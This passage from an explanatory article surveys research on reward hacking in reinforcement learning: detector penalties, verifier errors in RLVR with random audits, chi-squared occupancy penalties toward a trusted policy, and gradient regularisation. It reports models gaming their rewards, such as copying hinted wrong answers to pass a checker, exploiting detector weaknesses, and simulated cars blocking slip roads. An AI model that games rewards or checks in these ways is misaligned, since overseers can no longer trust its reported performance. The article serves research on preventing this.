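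The one failure with penalties shows the effective penalty shrinking as in the camera example. A wrong solution in the right format earned 0.5, and a hack that escaped the detector earned 3.5. The penalty was 3, so a flagged hack earned 0.5. The detector caught 90% of hacks, which gave an average reward of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This was more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so training reinforced hacking. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have reduced the model's reward more whenever the detector flagged an honest solution.

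Discarding can't make hacking unprofitable in this way, because a discarded response has no effect on the model, while a hack that the detector misses still earns 3.5. If the detector discards most of the responses, a few missed hacks can dominate the update, as happened in at least one run.

A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it prevents hacking. One detector, a language model judge, was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Penalties based on it still gave some protection, although its many false alarms held back the models' programming performance. Another detector, a simple classifier of the model's internal activations, was about 80% accurate, and no run with penalties based on it ended in hacking. These comparisons are rough because each setting had only three runs, and most runs ended either near zero or at 40–60%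 hacking. The models also sometimes seemed to learn to exploit weaknesses in the detector, which would make its misses systematic.

### When a checker accepts wrong answers

The reward for mathematics and programming often comes from an automatic checker, or verifier, which may accept a wrong answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this with a small task. A model with half a billion parameters had to turn six digits into a 12-digit answer by following a table of rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it.

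The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then trained for 20 rounds of GRPO. The table shows averages over five runs on test problems.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

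Copying took over even though correct and copied answers earned the same reward. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematical model, whichever kind of accepted answer is already more common becomes more so, because it appears more often in the training data, so training reinforces it more often. Copying was more common at the start, at 39% against 30.5% for correct answers.

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably solve the problem using the training record alone. Their proof compares our world with a second one in which right and wrong are swapped among the accepted answers. The checker gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training proceeds identically, and any rule that makes wrong answers rarer in one world makes right answers rarer in the other. The same argument applies to a Lagrange multiplier that depends only on the checker's output. The proof rules out a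 general guarantee, but a method may still work on a particular task, and a designer who knows more about the task may be able to exclude the second world.

An *audit* provides the missing information by revealing whether an accepted answer is really correct. The correction has four steps:

1. Audit each accepted answer with probability ρ.
2. Use the wrong answers found to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make accepted errors more common. Count each of these answers 1/ρ times.
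3. Remove the part of this change that would affect the total acceptance rate.
4. Subtract what remains, suitably scaled, from the ordinary GRPO update.

Step 3 keeps the acceptance rate roughly unaffected by the correction, so correct answers replace any errors the correction removes. The weighting in step 2 is the same remedy as raising P to allow for a camera that misses violations. If the program audits a quarter of the answers, each error it finds counts four times. This works because the program chooses which answers to audit at random, so the model can't shift its errors to a kind of answer that the program never audits.

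Each run generated 320 answers. Full auditing checked about 293 and partial auditing only 72, yet partial auditing kept about 97% of the improvement in correctness. Without step 3, the method amounts to a violation penalty on audited errors. This version eventually did about as well, with 98.4% correct under full auditing and 96.1% under partial auditing. Step 3 mainly made learning faster. After five rounds of full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of problems was 85% with step 3 and 66% without it.

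The task suited auditing. The hint encouraged one obvious kind of error, so a few audits could represent nearly all the errors, and the audit labels were always right. Random audits would seldom find a rare exploit, and auditors can't correct errors they don't recognise.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers who can't name the exploits in advance can penalise the agent for moving away from a policy they trust. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to such a policy. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the trusted one. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about the paper, Laidlaw explains that the trusted policy can represent the behaviour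 the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

In a traffic simulation, for example, a few automated cars had to reduce everyone's travel time, but they were trained only on a proxy, average speed. When cars drive as people usually do, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars, however, blocked the slip roads, which let motorway traffic move freely but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

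*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, which counts a disagreement between any two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the trained policy do worse than the trusted one.

Their main theorem limits how misleading the proxy can be. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the trusted policy. Let G be the new policy's gain in true return over the trusted policy, and G′ its gain in proxy return, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. Then

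G ≥ (G′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the trusted policy's. For each state and action, square the new policy's share of visits and divide by the trusted policy's share, then add up the results and subtract 1. The bound follows in three steps:

1. Under the trusted policy, split the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward.
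2. Average this over the new policy's visits. G′ is then rG plus √(1 − r²) times the average error.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can be at most √χ². Rearranging gives the bound.

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and a behaviour rises from 10% of visits to 20% while everything else stays in proportion. Then χ² is about 0.11 and the term subtracted from G′ is 0.2, so a proxy gain of 0.3 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. If the behaviour rises to 100% of visits, χ² is 9, and the proxy gain has to exceed 1.8 before the theorem guarantees any improvement. If the trusted policy never shows the behaviour, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

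This suggests maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The trusted policy has no proxy gain and no penalty, so the best policy for this objective is at least as good as the trusted one on the true reward, though it may be no better. The designer has to guess r, because measuring it requires the true reward.

### Why compare occupancy measures?

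Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, usually on the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the trained model and those of the model it started from. Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures instead, because small changes in an agent's actions can add up. Suppose a robot crosses a warehouse in 100 steps, and the chance of it turning into a forbidden aisle rises from 0.1% to 1% per step. Its action probabilities hardly change, but the share of trips that enter the aisle rises from about 10% to 63%.

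The same thing happened in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the trusted policy's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that penalties on action probabilities can't in general provide a bound like the one above. The two comparisons can differ for an agent that takes many steps, but they are equivalent for a chatbot trained on single responses, because the whole response counts as one action.

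The χ² divergence also penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL divergence does. If the new policy takes an action in some state 1,000 times as often as the trusted policy, each time it takes that action adds about 7 to the KL divergence and 999 to χ².

The program can't calculate these divergences exactly in a large task, so it estimates them from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart. That estimate is another measurement that could be wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up paper, counts visits directly when there are few enough states and actions.

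The table shows median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
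| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in every task and did better than the usual KL penalty. However, each result is for the best penalty weight tested, as judged by the true reward, and a designer couldn't choose the weight that way in practice. The occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than the KL penalty, so a rough guess at the weight may be good enough.

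### What if the trusted policy is poor?

Staying close to a trusted policy also limits how much the agent can improve. In glucose control, the occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the trusted policy and training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only 11%. If the trusted policy already exploits the reward, staying close preserves the exploit. The model in the digit task gave accepted but wrong answers 39% of the time before GRPO, so a strict penalty for diverging from that model would have kept the rate near 39%. The penalty is also a poor way to introduce new behaviour. If the trusted parcel robot never inspects, a single inspection makes the χ² divergence infinite.

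*Gradient regularisation* does not need a trusted policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the model changes its score a lot. They subtract a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. They estimate this term's effect by calculating a second gradient at slightly different parameters. In one experiment, this added 0.09 seconds to an update, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

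The researchers trained two small models on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer and its format, or from another small language model acting as a judge. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved.

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
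| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No added penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points and the larger one's by almost nothing. This fits the idea that staying close to the starting model does more harm when that model is poor, although two models are not much evidence. With the judge, which was easier to fool, the KL penalty prevented the larger model from failing almost completely. Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases, but the results for the larger model come from single runs, and these experiments didn't include a χ² penalty.

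The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly. These assumptions are hard to justify for text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a region where the proxy reward is flat but wrong. Moya and colleagues give the extreme example of a checker that accepts every answer. The gradient is then zero, so the added term has no effect, however many answers are wrong. In their simulations of a simple choice problem, errors that the checker accepted became more common even with gradient regularisation.

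Another approach is to filter what the agent learns from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that checks each new experience whose reward differs from what it predicted. The agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the experience and one without, and scores both using its current estimates of reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method did about as well as training on the true reward, whereas freezing the initial policy did much worse on the robot tasks. The main experiments used the true simulator to score the copies, which would be difficult outside a simulation. The agent also needs some initial experience without the exploit. For the gridworlds, the researchers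 got this by building versions with the exploit removed, which required knowing what the exploit was.
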